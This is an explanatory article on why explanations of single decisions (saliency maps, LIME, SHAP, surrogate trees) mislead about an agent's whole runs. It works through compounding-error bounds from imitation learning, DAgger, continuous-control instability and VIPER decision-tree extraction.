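# Why explanations of individual decisions mislead about an agent's trajectories

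## What is an explanation of one decision, and what is a trajectory?

Warehouse robots, game-playing programs and language models that operate software all take many actions in a row, and each action changes the situation for the next. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence have built many tools that explain a single choice, such as why a robot turned left at a particular spot. People who test or supervise these systems often use such an explanation to predict how the system will behave over a whole task, but the prediction can be wrong even when the explanation is correct.

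### Agents and their runs

A delivery robot has to carry a parcel down an office corridor ten cells long and three lanes wide, from cell 1 to a door at cell 10. The robot is an *agent*, a system that acts repeatedly, with each action affecting what it observes next. At every step it is in some *state*, which here consists of its cell, its lane, and whether anything stands in the cell ahead. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. This robot's policy is to drive down the middle lane and wait if something is in the way. In general, a policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each available action a in each state s.

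A *trajectory*, or run, is the sequence of states, actions and observations from the start of the task to its end. The number of steps in it is the *horizon*, T. A *rollout* is a run in which a policy acts on its own in an environment.

The *state distribution* records how often each state occurs under a given policy. It depends on both the policy and the environment. In an empty corridor the robot spends one step in each cell, so each cell accounts for a tenth of the run. If a trolley in cell 5 blocks the robot for ten steps, the same policy produces a run of twenty steps, eleven of them in cell 4. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) averages this distribution over all steps to express the total cost of a run as the number of steps, T, times the average cost of the states the policy visits. The total cost therefore depends on which states the policy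 reaches as well as on what it does in them.

For an agent built on a language model, the state is much larger. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) defines the agent's policy over the entire interaction history, which includes the original request, every earlier action and every tool result or document returned. Two moments with the same latest message can therefore be different states. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines success and failure for these agents over the full trajectory.

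### How researchers explain a single decision

A *step explanation* explains one decision in one state. Many step explanations are *attributions*, scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

If the robot steers by camera, a *saliency map* displays such scores as a heat map over the image, highlighting the pixels that mattered most to the action. One way to compute it is to blur a small patch, run the policy again, record how far the output moves, and repeat for each patch. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes other methods that trace gradients back through the neural network or use attention modules, which are components that make the network concentrate on certain regions. The map explains only this action on this image. The policy stays fixed, and the method uses no information about what happens after the action.

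LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates many altered copies of the state being explained. It records the policy's output on each copy and fits a linear model to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The explanation is the linear model's weights, which describe how the output of a fixed policy would respond to modest changes around this one state. LIME does not run the environment forward from any of the copies.

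SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from cooperative game theory. It treats the features of the state as players who produce the output together, and it estimates each feature's Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. The values add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known. To compute them, someone has to decide how the policy would act with a feature missing. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) shows how much the values depend on that choice.

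In their example, a vehicle reads a road sign that gives a direction and a distance, and turns right. Agent A follows the direction and picks a turn at random when the direction is missing. Agent B turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance, and picks at random only when both are missing. Both always turn right when they see the whole sign. For agent A, the direction scores ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5 and the distance scores 0. For agent B, either feature alone is enough, so each scores ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25. The agents' explanations therefore differ even though both turn right.

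A *surrogate* is a simpler model, often a small decision tree, that researchers fit to copy the agent's choices in a form people can read. For the robot, it might be "if the next cell is occupied, wait; otherwise drive on", and the branch that applies in the current state serves as the reason for the current action. *Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's actions match the agent's, usually averaged over a set of states. The choice of set matters because the same tree can score well on one set and badly on another.

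All four methods concern what the agent does, not what results from it. In Beechey and colleagues' junction example, the sign fully accounts for which way the agent turns, but it doesn't affect the distance travelled because the left and right routes to the destination are equally long. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, gives a numerical example of the same confusion in a small grid where going north is best in every cell. In the first cell, the vertical coordinate's Shapley value for the agent's estimate of future reward is −0.5, because knowing that coordinate lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8. But the agent would collect 8 from there whatever it could see, so the coordinate contributes nothing to its actual reward.

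The group's remedy is to measure how information affects the reward the agent goes on to collect. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that even this calculation changes the policy in only one state.

A score of 0.25 for "distance" also does not settle what the vehicle would do at a different distance. To get a prediction from an attribution, a reader has to add a rule, such as "a positive score means that more of this feature makes the action more likely". Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat any such rule as a hypothesis test whose only input is the attribution, and ask how well the best possible test could do. They proved that for SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, on model classes about as rich as ordinary neural networks, no rule can guarantee better than random guessing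 about how the output changes as one feature varies near the example. A positive score does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature is irrelevant. This is a worst case over all models in the class, so a given rule may still work well for a given agent, but somebody has to show that it does. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead querying the model many times on the inputs of interest.

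Few methods explain a stretch of a run. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, and counted 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain an action and only 13 that explain a sequence of interactions. The survey tentatively attributes the imbalance to the influence of research on classifiers, where nearly every method explains either one output or the whole model. Classifiers have no runs, so researchers there didn't need a third category. The policy-level works only partly fill the gap. Half of them produce readable policies, including surrogates. These give the action for each state but leave the reader to work out which states will come up.

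### Three uses of an explanation

People want explanations of agents for at least three purposes: to predict the next action, to forecast a whole run, and to diagnose a run that has ended. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) proposes separate tests for predicting an agent's next action and for recognising its goal. It also lists investigating faults after deployment among the main reasons for wanting explanations. Gyevnar and Towers consider next-action prediction easy to test but of little explanatory value over long horizons. Agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a person would have to read hundreds of explanations to work out the larger pattern.

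Explanations can help people predict an agent's next action. In an experiment in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's run, guessed its next action, read an explanation and guessed again. The odds of a correct guess were 4 to 18 times as high with the paper's own explanations as with the three alternatives, one of which was no explanation.

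That success does not carry over to longer stretches of behaviour. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with its own goal: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as fast as possible. A hundred participants saw a game screen with an explanation and picked the agent's goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With a plain statement of the agent's next action, they were right 28.7% of the time, which is close to chance even though no explanation could be better for predicting that action. With saliency maps, they were right 22.5% of the time, and for each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong.

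The two explanations that dealt with the future did better. A summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps reached 34.9%, and a video of the agent playing on from a similar situation reached 53.0%. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since with the next-action statement, people who felt surer were right less often. The participants were members of the public who spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey, so developers might do better. Picking a goal from a list is also a coarser task than forecasting a run, but someone who cannot tell whether an agent is playing to survive or to die cannot be expected to forecast where it will be a hundred steps later.

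Diagnosis starts with a recorded run. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a failed run of a language-model agent may contain dozens or hundreds of steps, with the decisive error introduced by a single early one. An accurate explanation of the last step may then show only that the agent acted sensibly on a false belief it had picked up much earlier. On benchmark tasks such as airline customer service, Chaduvula and colleagues compared two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, with a language model that checked the complete log of each run against a list of requirements. SHAP and LIME could show which broad kinds of behaviour, such as recovering from errors, were associated with success across many runs, but only the language model could reliably show which requirement the agent had violated in a particular failed run. The comparison was somewhat uneven,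 because the attribution methods worked from summary categories while the language model had the whole log. That difference matters in practice because the information needed for diagnosis lies in the order of events.

### Two kinds of covariate shift

*Covariate shift* is a difference between the states a model was fitted or tested on and the states it is used in. It can arise in two ways, which call for different precautions.

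In the first, the surrogate's own errors cause the shift. Fitting a surrogate is a form of *behaviour cloning*, which means learning a policy by supervised prediction of an expert's recorded actions. Here the agent is the expert. Suppose a tree copies the delivery robot almost perfectly in the middle lane, where all the recorded data come from. When the tree drives the robot, one slight steering error puts the robot in the left lane. The tree has no examples from there, so its next choice is more likely to be wrong too, and such errors can accumulate over a long horizon. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that learns from human driving data. In the data, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so the system comes to rely on its own previous action. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking, even though the environment has not changed. *An Introduction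 to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates that a learner and an expert can start from the same state and end up far apart.

A person who forecasts a run from step explanations is in much the same position as the tree. They apply their own rule to the current state, imagine the result, and apply the rule again. Nothing corrects the imagined run if it departs from the real one.

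In the second kind, the environment changes and the policy stays the same. For example, the robot moves to another building or starts from the far end of the corridor. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists changes to the starting states, the way states produce observations, the hardware or software that executes the policy, the dynamics of the environment, and the rewards. The paper uses "distributional shift" only for changes of this kind, and not for differences in visited states that arise only from learning. Writers on imitation learning call those differences "covariate shift", so it is worth checking which kind of shift a paper means.

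In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) tested how well people predict an agent's behaviour from a new starting state. They trained an agent to reach a target in a grid of four rooms, always starting in the same room, and showed participants ten videos of it doing so. Then they placed the agent in a different room, where it usually failed, and asked which of three continuations was the real one. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Participants who had watched randomly chosen runs were right 4% of the time, and those who had watched runs through the states where the policy most strongly favoured one action were right 14.6% of the time. Each group had only about ten people, but scores that far below chance suggest that the videos misled them. The researchers noticed that some participants assumed an agent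 that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The videos were accurate and showed whole runs, which is more than an explanation of a single step shows.

Rolling out a surrogate in the original environment can expose the first kind of shift but not the second. To anticipate the second, someone has to know or guess what will change.

Accurate explanations of individual steps are misleading in three situations. The first is shift, where a run leads into states that nobody examined. The second is unequal stakes, where a mistake in one state, such as beside an open stairwell, does more harm than a hundred mistakes elsewhere, and an average over states doesn't show the difference. The third is dependence between decisions, where an action makes sense, or does harm, only in combination with earlier or later ones.

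## How fast do small errors grow over a run?

Researchers on imitation learning have worked out how far a copy that is nearly right at each step can stray over a whole run. Their results also apply to explanation, with the agent as the expert and the surrogate as the learner. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) uses this setup and derives a bound on the difference in performance between the two. The main theorems hold for any policy, so the "expert" need not be skilled. They also cover a person who forecasts a run step by step.

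In the theory, each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The cost can come from the task, for example 1 for every step in which the delivery robot gets no closer to the door. It can also be 1 whenever the surrogate picks a different action than the agent would have. In that case the agent's total is zero and the surrogate's total is the number of disagreements.

### From one disagreement to a lost run

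Let ε be the probability that the surrogate and the agent choose different actions, averaged over the states in the agent's own runs of T steps. A fidelity of 99% on those states means ε = 0.01. Suppose that both policies are deterministic, that they start in the same state, and that chance events are the same in both runs for as long as the policies act alike. Until their first disagreement, the two policies pass through the same states, which are the ones the agent visits in its own run. The runs can therefore first diverge at step t only if the surrogate disagrees with the agent in the state the agent reaches at step t. Let ε_t be the probability of that disagreement. The probability that the runs diverge at some point is then at most ε_1 + … + ε_T, which equals Tε.

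Once the runs have parted, ε is no guide, because it describes the agent's states and the surrogate may now be somewhere else. At worst, every remaining step costs 1, and there are at most T of them. A chance of at most Tε of losing at most T steps gives

J(surrogate) ≤ J(agent) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost of a run. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved this quadratic bound. Under it, doubling the length of the run can quadruple the damage.

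The table compares two extreme cases, one in which an error loses the rest of the run and one in which it loses only one step. Both cases assume that the surrogate errs independently at each step.

| Fidelity | Steps in the run | Chance of at least one disagreement | Average steps lost if an error forfeits the rest | Average steps lost if an error costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
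| 99% | 100 | 63% | 37 | 1 |
| 99% | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 901 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 10% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1 |

The figure of 37 comes from a sum that Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) use in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* to explain the quadratic bound. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the agent then loses the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. Multiplying the two and summing over all steps gives 37 when T = 100 and ε = 0.01. For the same values, the quadratic bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 steps, which is the whole run, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case.

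The surrogate has to make a tenth as many errors per step to stay accurate for the same share of a run that is ten times as long. Few people forecast as well as the surrogates in the table. Someone who predicts an agent's next action correctly nine times in ten has a 65% chance of making at least one error in the first ten steps, again assuming independent errors.

With 99% fidelity over 100 steps, the average loss is 37 steps if an error also ruins every later step, but 1 if it affects only its own step. Fidelity doesn't measure which of these happens. The figure of 37 also assumes that errors are independent. A surrogate could instead get every step wrong in one run out of a hundred and every step right in the others, or it could make exactly one error in every run. Its fidelity is 99% in both cases, but it departs from the agent in 1% of runs in the first case and in 100% in the second.

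The T²ε bound describes a worst case, and such cases exist. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which a model predicts each output from the one before. If the model always sees the correct previous output, it errs with probability ε. If it has to use its own previous output, one error makes the following outputs wrong until another error cancels it. With ε = 0.01, the paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 1 when the model always sees the correct previous output.

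### Errors that the agent could put right

The gap between 37 lost steps and 1 depends on *recoverability*, or how easily the expert can repair a single wrong action. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell measure it with a number u, which here is the most steps that one wrong action can lose when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A small u means that mistakes are easy to repair. If the robot's surrogate swerves into the left lane and the real policy would steer back within two steps, u is about 2. Beside an open stairwell, one wrong turn can lose every remaining step, and u is as large as T.

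Their second bound uses u. Imagine a run in which the surrogate drives for the first t steps and the agent drives for the rest. Letting the surrogate drive for one step more adds at most u, and only if the surrogate would choose differently from the agent in the state it has reached. Adding up these increments from t = 0 to t = T gives

J(surrogate) ≤ J(agent) + uTε′.

Unlike ε, the error ε′ is the rate of disagreement in the states that the surrogate itself reaches. This bound grows linearly with the run length T as long as u stays fixed. In the worst case, u is of order T and the bound again grows quadratically.

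Whether a run can recover from an error depends on the agent and its environment, and a surrogate cannot make recovery more likely. An agent that has learned to act sensibly only in familiar states will not recover once it reaches an unfamiliar one. For example, Frost and colleagues placed a grid agent in a new room, where it usually failed.

A low ε on the agent's states doesn't guarantee a low ε′, so the surrogate has to learn from the states it will actually meet. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced, arranges this in a loop:

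1. The expert acts, and the learner fits a policy to the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner's policy acts, and the algorithm records the states it reaches.
3. The expert says what it would have done in each of those states.
4. The algorithm adds these answers to all the earlier data and fits a new policy. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies produced has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant. ε_N is the error rate of the single policy in the learner's class that best fits the states collected over all N rounds. The guarantee assumes unlimited sample runs in each round, but Ross and colleagues also give versions for finite samples.

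DAgger's main drawback in robotics is that a human expert has to label thousands of strange situations, often without feeling the effect of their own corrections. This drawback mostly disappears when the expert is a program, because anyone with access to the agent can put it in any state a simulator can produce and record its action. Some methods that extract decision trees from trained agents do this. However, DAgger cannot lower ε_N beyond what the class allows. If no small tree copies the agent well on the relevant states, even the best one makes errors that add up over T steps.

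### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy and whether the expert's runs cover the states the learner will reach. They illustrate the resulting regimes with a drone learning to fly through a forest.

In the easy regime, the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, so with enough data the learner can drive its error to zero, leaving no error to compound. In the hard regime, the class doesn't contain the expert's policy, and the learner can reach states the expert never visits. The recorded data contain no examples of how to recover from those states, so growth of order T²ε is unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can consult the expert during training.

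The "Goldilocks" regime lies between them. The class still lacks the expert's policy, but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally, so that no state is more than C times as common in the learner's runs as in the expert's. Plain behaviour cloning then has an extra loss of at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With T = 100, ε = 0.01, u = 1 and C = 5, the bound is 5 steps instead of 100. If C is 1,000, because the expert almost never enters the states where the learner ends up, the bound is 100 steps again. Spencer and colleagues also propose ALICE, a family of algorithms that run the learner in a simulator to find which states it reaches, then adjust the fit to the recorded demonstrations accordingly. These algorithms bring the growth back to order Tε without querying the expert again.

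Which regime a surrogate falls in depends on the agent's habits as well as the surrogate's form. A smoother agent can be harder to copy from recorded runs alone, because those runs contain fewer examples of the agent correcting itself. The delivery robot's recorded runs never leave the middle lane, which puts a simple surrogate in the hard regime. If the floor were slippery and the robot sometimes slid into a side lane and corrected itself, the same surrogate could learn from those corrections.

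Spencer and colleagues also found that the benchmarks commonly used at the time were all in the easy regime, where plain cloning did very well. Good results on these benchmarks are weak evidence about surrogates that cannot represent the agent's policy.

### When cloning avoids the quadratic growth

Ross and Bagnell's bound describes how much damage a given error rate could do. It does not show that a learner with a reasonable amount of data would end up with a policy that does that much damage. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's own worst-case example, behaviour cloning copies the expert perfectly after a single recorded run.

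They then showed that, with N recorded runs in an environment with |S| states, even the best possible algorithm has an expected shortfall of order |S|T²/N in the worst case. This holds even if the learner can query the expert while it acts. In a state it never saw in training, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where each action leads. Knowing the environment's dynamics helps, because the learner can plan a way back to states it has seen. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) showed in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that this knowledge lowers the growth from T² to T^1.5.

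The result that seemed to establish quadratic growth allows a separate, unrelated rule for each step of the run, but most learned policies use the same parameters at every step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that sharing parameters across steps makes a large difference to how fast errors grow.

They analyse cloning with the *log loss*. If the learner gave probability p to the expert's action, the penalty is log(1/p), which is about 0.01 for p = 0.99, about 4.6 for p = 0.01, and infinite for p = 0. The penalties over a run add up to the negative logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so minimising the total means choosing the policy that makes the recorded runs, as wholes, most probable. The learner therefore estimates the distribution of entire trajectories, although it appears to fit one action at a time.

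Let Π be the learner's class of policies and |Π| the number of policies in it. Let n be the number of recorded runs and R the largest total reward that a run can earn. If the expert is deterministic and its policy is in Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where J now stands for expected reward. The length of the run appears nowhere in the formula. Take a class of a million policies, δ = 0.05 and a task that pays 1 for success and 0 for failure. About 1,400 recorded runs are enough to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, whether each run has ten steps or ten thousand. If reward instead accrues at every step, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with the horizon. Quadratic growth returns when the policy has separate parameters for each step, because log |Π| is then itself proportional to T. This is the situation in the lower bound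 of Rajaraman and colleagues, so the two results don't conflict.

The proof relies on the probability that the two policies choose different actions anywhere in a run, which Foster and colleagues call ρ. The shortfall is at most R times ρ. For a deterministic expert, ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner chooses the actions, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. The older argument starts from an average error per step, and its bound is multiplied by T when it moves from the expert's states to the learner's. An argument about whole runs can make the same move without that factor.

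Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training imitators on runs of 50 to 500 steps. In Walker2d, a simulated walking task, and the Atari game BeamRider, the shortfall barely depended on run length, and in BeamRider it fell slightly as runs got longer. The shortfall rose with run length in a task of closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this rise to the task itself, since longer bracket sequences need a more complex policy.

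Experts that choose actions at random are harder to copy. If such an expert receives reward at every step, the number of runs needed to copy it can grow with the square of the run length T in the worst case, and querying the expert during training doesn't generally prevent this. The number may still grow only linearly if no single action changes the expected total reward by much.

### Surrogates that are too simple

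Every imitator in those experiments had the same network architecture as its expert, so its class contained the expert's policy. A readable surrogate is usually too simple to reproduce the agent's policy exactly. The corridor robot is an exception because its policy is a two-branch tree, and a neural network trained on an easy task may also behave like one. In such cases the result of Foster and colleagues applies in full. Otherwise the learner's class does not contain the expert's policy, which theorists call *misspecification*. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) describes the resulting error as irreducible, in that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it.

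Foster and colleagues briefly discuss the case where the best policy in the class still disagrees with a deterministic expert at an average rate of ε_apx per step. Cloning that simply counts errors then has a shortfall of order RT(log |Π|/n + ε_apx). This again includes the factor T, which in general no analysis can remove. Collecting more runs shrinks the first term but not RTε_apx.

Cloning with log loss keeps its guarantee only under the stricter condition that some policy in the class is close to the expert in χ²-divergence. This measure compares the probabilities that the two policies give to entire runs, and it is infinite if the expert can produce a run that the other policy cannot. An ordinary decision tree names one action per leaf. If it disagrees with the agent in even one state that the agent reaches, it gives zero probability to a run that the agent produces, and the divergence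 is infinite. The guarantee therefore seems not to cover the typical readable surrogate, although this is an inference from the theorem of Foster and colleagues, who do not discuss explanation. A tree with probabilities at its leaves can meet the condition in principle, if it never rules out what the agent does and stays close to the agent over whole runs.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study misspecification in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. One likely source they name is distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student, which is similar to fitting a surrogate. They construct problems in which the class contains a policy whose runs are very similar to the expert's, but cloning with log loss picks a worse one, and the resulting error grows in proportion to T.

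They also prove that any method that fits the policy one step at a time, using a sum of losses over steps, can end up about T times as far from the expert as the best policy in the class. This is also a worst case, and in the problem they construct to prove it, the best policy differs from the expert by an exponentially small amount.

The ρ-estimator avoids the factor by comparing candidate policies on the probability of entire runs, but it takes too much computation to be practical for large classes of policies. It is feasible for a short list because it only has to compare the candidates in pairs. Someone who has fitted ten probabilistic surrogates could use it to choose among them, but not to improve them.

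Access to the agent does not always help either. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes problems in which the expert lies outside the learner's policy class and the number of queries needed may grow exponentially with the horizon. That result concerns finding a policy that earns as much reward as the expert, not copying the expert, so it has little bearing on surrogates used only as explanations.

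Foster and colleagues' inequality, "shortfall at most R times ρ", is still useful with an imperfect surrogate because it holds whether or not the class contains the expert. Anyone with recorded runs of a deterministic agent can estimate ρ, without letting the surrogate control any runs, by counting the runs in which a deterministic surrogate disagrees with the agent at least once. If it disagrees somewhere in 30 of 1,000 fresh runs, the shortfall in the same environment is at most about 3% of R, apart from sampling error. For long runs, the count will often be discouragingly high, since a surrogate with 99% fidelity and independent errors disagrees somewhere in 63% of runs of 100 steps. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses a similar measure for experts outside the class. It calculates the probability of any deviation during a run in the training environment and in one with changed dynamics,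 and uses the larger value.

Noise in the recorded runs is a separate difficulty. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert that takes its intended action with probability 1 − η and a noisy one otherwise. The learner sees only the noisy runs but has to match the clean policy. Even if the learner's policy class contains the clean policy, noise can multiply the number of runs needed by about (1 − η)^−(T+2), where T is the number of steps in a run. For 100 steps, that is roughly 190 times as many runs with 5% noise and 46,000 times as many with 10%. If the learner can instead query the noisy expert in the states the learner itself reaches, the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with T. In experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, querying did much better than learning from fixed runs when the noise was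 high, and about as well when there was none.

This matters for explanation when someone has logged an agent while it was exploring or otherwise choosing actions partly at random, and wants to know how it will behave without that randomness. If the agent will keep the same randomness, the noisy policy is the one to copy and the problem doesn't arise.

### Continuous actions

All the bounds so far treat two policies' actions as either the same or different. This works poorly for continuous actions such as a steering angle or a motor torque. A surrogate that outputs 10.01 degrees where the agent outputs 10 would count as disagreeing, so its fidelity would be close to zero on every state. For these actions, error growth depends on the size of the difference and how much the environment amplifies or shrinks it.

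If the environment and policy together multiply any deviation by 1.1 at each step, an initial error of one millimetre grows to nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. If they multiply it by 0.9, the total deviation never exceeds a centimetre, even if every step adds a new one-millimetre error. Control engineers call the second kind of system *stable*. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues describe stability as the counterpart of recoverability for continuous control.

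Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that imitation can be unsafe even when the environment and the expert are both stable. In some problems, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and deviations die out exponentially fast both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. Even then, any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from recorded runs can have a much larger error when it is in control than it has on the expert's states, and the ratio between the two can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

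The proof uses two environments, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The recorded runs don't show which environment the learner is in. A learner could stay safe in both by doing nothing, but it would then imitate the expert poorly. If it imitates well, it destabilises at least one environment, where small errors grow exponentially. In simulations of one such system, sending no control signal led to larger errors at first but eventually outperformed every learned policy.

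This is again a worst case, and it has exceptions. Plain cloning works if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the nearby states. The result also need not apply to policies that are not smooth, that depend on earlier states, or whose randomness varies with the state. One example is *action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. Zhang and colleagues proved that long enough chunks prevent exponential growth when the environment is stable by itself.

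Simchowitz and colleagues showed that in an unstable environment, no algorithm that learns only from recordings of the expert acting normally can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues analyse the remedy of adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording. The noise pushes the expert slightly off course, so the data show how it corrects itself. They proved that this is enough to avoid exponential growth, without the repeated rounds of questions that DAgger uses.

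A linear surrogate of a robot controller is smooth and deterministic, so the first theorem covers it. The theorem doesn't cover a decision tree surrogate, whose output jumps at branch points, but the tree isn't guaranteed to do better. People who explain an agent can usually perturb it, query it or run it in a simulator, which the theorems don't allow for. People who work only from logs don't have these options.

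Even in benign systems, the same error per step can have different effects. Many robots pass a policy's output to a low-level controller that pulls the arm towards the requested position. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, found that this controller's settings determine how far a given prediction error spreads. A soft, heavily damped controller gives the tightest limit on failure, and a stiff, lightly damped one gives the loosest. Comparing candidate systems only by their prediction error on held-out data can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

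Measurements suggest that small errors often grow in practice. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports tests in which researchers introduced an error in individual states and tracked its spread, both with and without replanning. Few states were clearly stable, and errors often grew in the states where the growth rate could be determined. The rate varied widely between states and depended on how long the researchers tracked the error, because errors grew quickly at first and then levelled off. A growth rate measured over a few steps in one part of a task therefore poorly predicts the error at the end of a long run.

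## Does a surrogate that matches an agent state by state also behave like it?

Researchers usually test a surrogate by comparing its actions with the agent's on recorded states. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for example, trains a decision tree to copy each agent in a team. The trees learn from 100,000 recorded state-action pairs, and fidelity is the share of 20,000 held-out pairs on which the tree picks the agent's action. The tree controls nothing during this test, so a high score doesn't show which states it would reach if it were in control.

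The way to find out is to let the surrogate act on its own. Comparing its reward with the agent's then shows whether it does the task as well, and comparing their paths shows whether it passes through the same states about as often. Neither result follows from the other, or from fidelity. Suppose a surrogate of the delivery robot steers into the left lane in cell 1 and then drives straight to the door. On the ten states of the robot's run, it disagrees with the robot only in the first, so its fidelity is 90%. If changing lanes takes no extra time, it also earns the same reward. But it spends nine of its ten steps in a lane that the robot never uses.

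*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a decision tree that copies a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. On identical recorded states, the tree's force rises and falls with the network's, though in steps. In separate rollouts, the network applies finely graded forces and barely moves the cart, while the tree switches rapidly between fixed forces.

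### How VIPER extracts a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which builds on DAgger by also using how much each mistake would reduce the agent's expected future reward. Later work on extracting trees routinely uses VIPER as a baseline.

That information comes from the agent's *Q-function*. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its own policy afterwards. V(s) is the total to expect if it follows its own policy from the start. V(s) − Q(s, a) is therefore the cost of a single departure from the agent's policy. VIPER works in rounds:

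1. As in DAgger, the latest tree acts (in the first round, the agent itself), the agent labels the states that come up with its own actions, and these join the data from earlier rounds.
2. VIPER draws a training sample from the whole collection. The chance of drawing a state is proportional to V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a) available there, which is what the worst possible action would cost.
3. CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees, fits a new tree to the sample.

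After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in cross-validation. Suppose the worst action beside an open stairwell would reduce the delivery robot's reward by 50 units, and the worst action in the open corridor would reduce it by 2. VIPER then samples the stairwell state 25 times as often as the corridor state, so a small tree's few branches will be used to get the stairwell state right.

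For agents without a Q-function, VIPER instead uses the log probability the agent gives each action. The weight then measures how strongly the agent prefers its most likely action to its least likely one. This is a good guide to how much the choice of action matters only if the agent's preference is strongest in the states where the choice matters most.

The weighting has a theoretical basis. Bastani and colleagues prove that the reward the surrogate loses relative to the agent equals the average of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the states that the surrogate itself visits, multiplied by the number of steps T. DAgger's bound on the loss is uTε plus a constant, where u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose in any state. Training on the weighted errors replaces this with Tε plus a constant, where ε already accounts for the reward lost to each error. A surrogate can therefore be wrong often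 without losing much reward, provided that it is right in the states where mistakes lose the most. The proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so VIPER is a heuristic based on the theorem.

In the 2018 experiments, VIPER matched the scores of several neural networks. On the Atari game Pong, a network that played from the screen image scored the maximum of 21, and so did a VIPER tree of 769 nodes that received seven numbers describing the ball and paddle. DAgger's tree had 7,967 nodes for the same score. On the cart-pole task, a tree with three nodes, which applies a single yes-or-no test, kept the pole up for the full 200 steps. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 to the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, far too many to read.

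These comparisons were all based on reward. A test on a simplified version of Pong showed that such comparisons can miss failures. A tree of 31 nodes played perfectly in rollouts, as the original network had. Bastani and colleagues then used a theorem prover to check every possible start in the upper half of the screen and found one from which the tree would lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not fail from that start.

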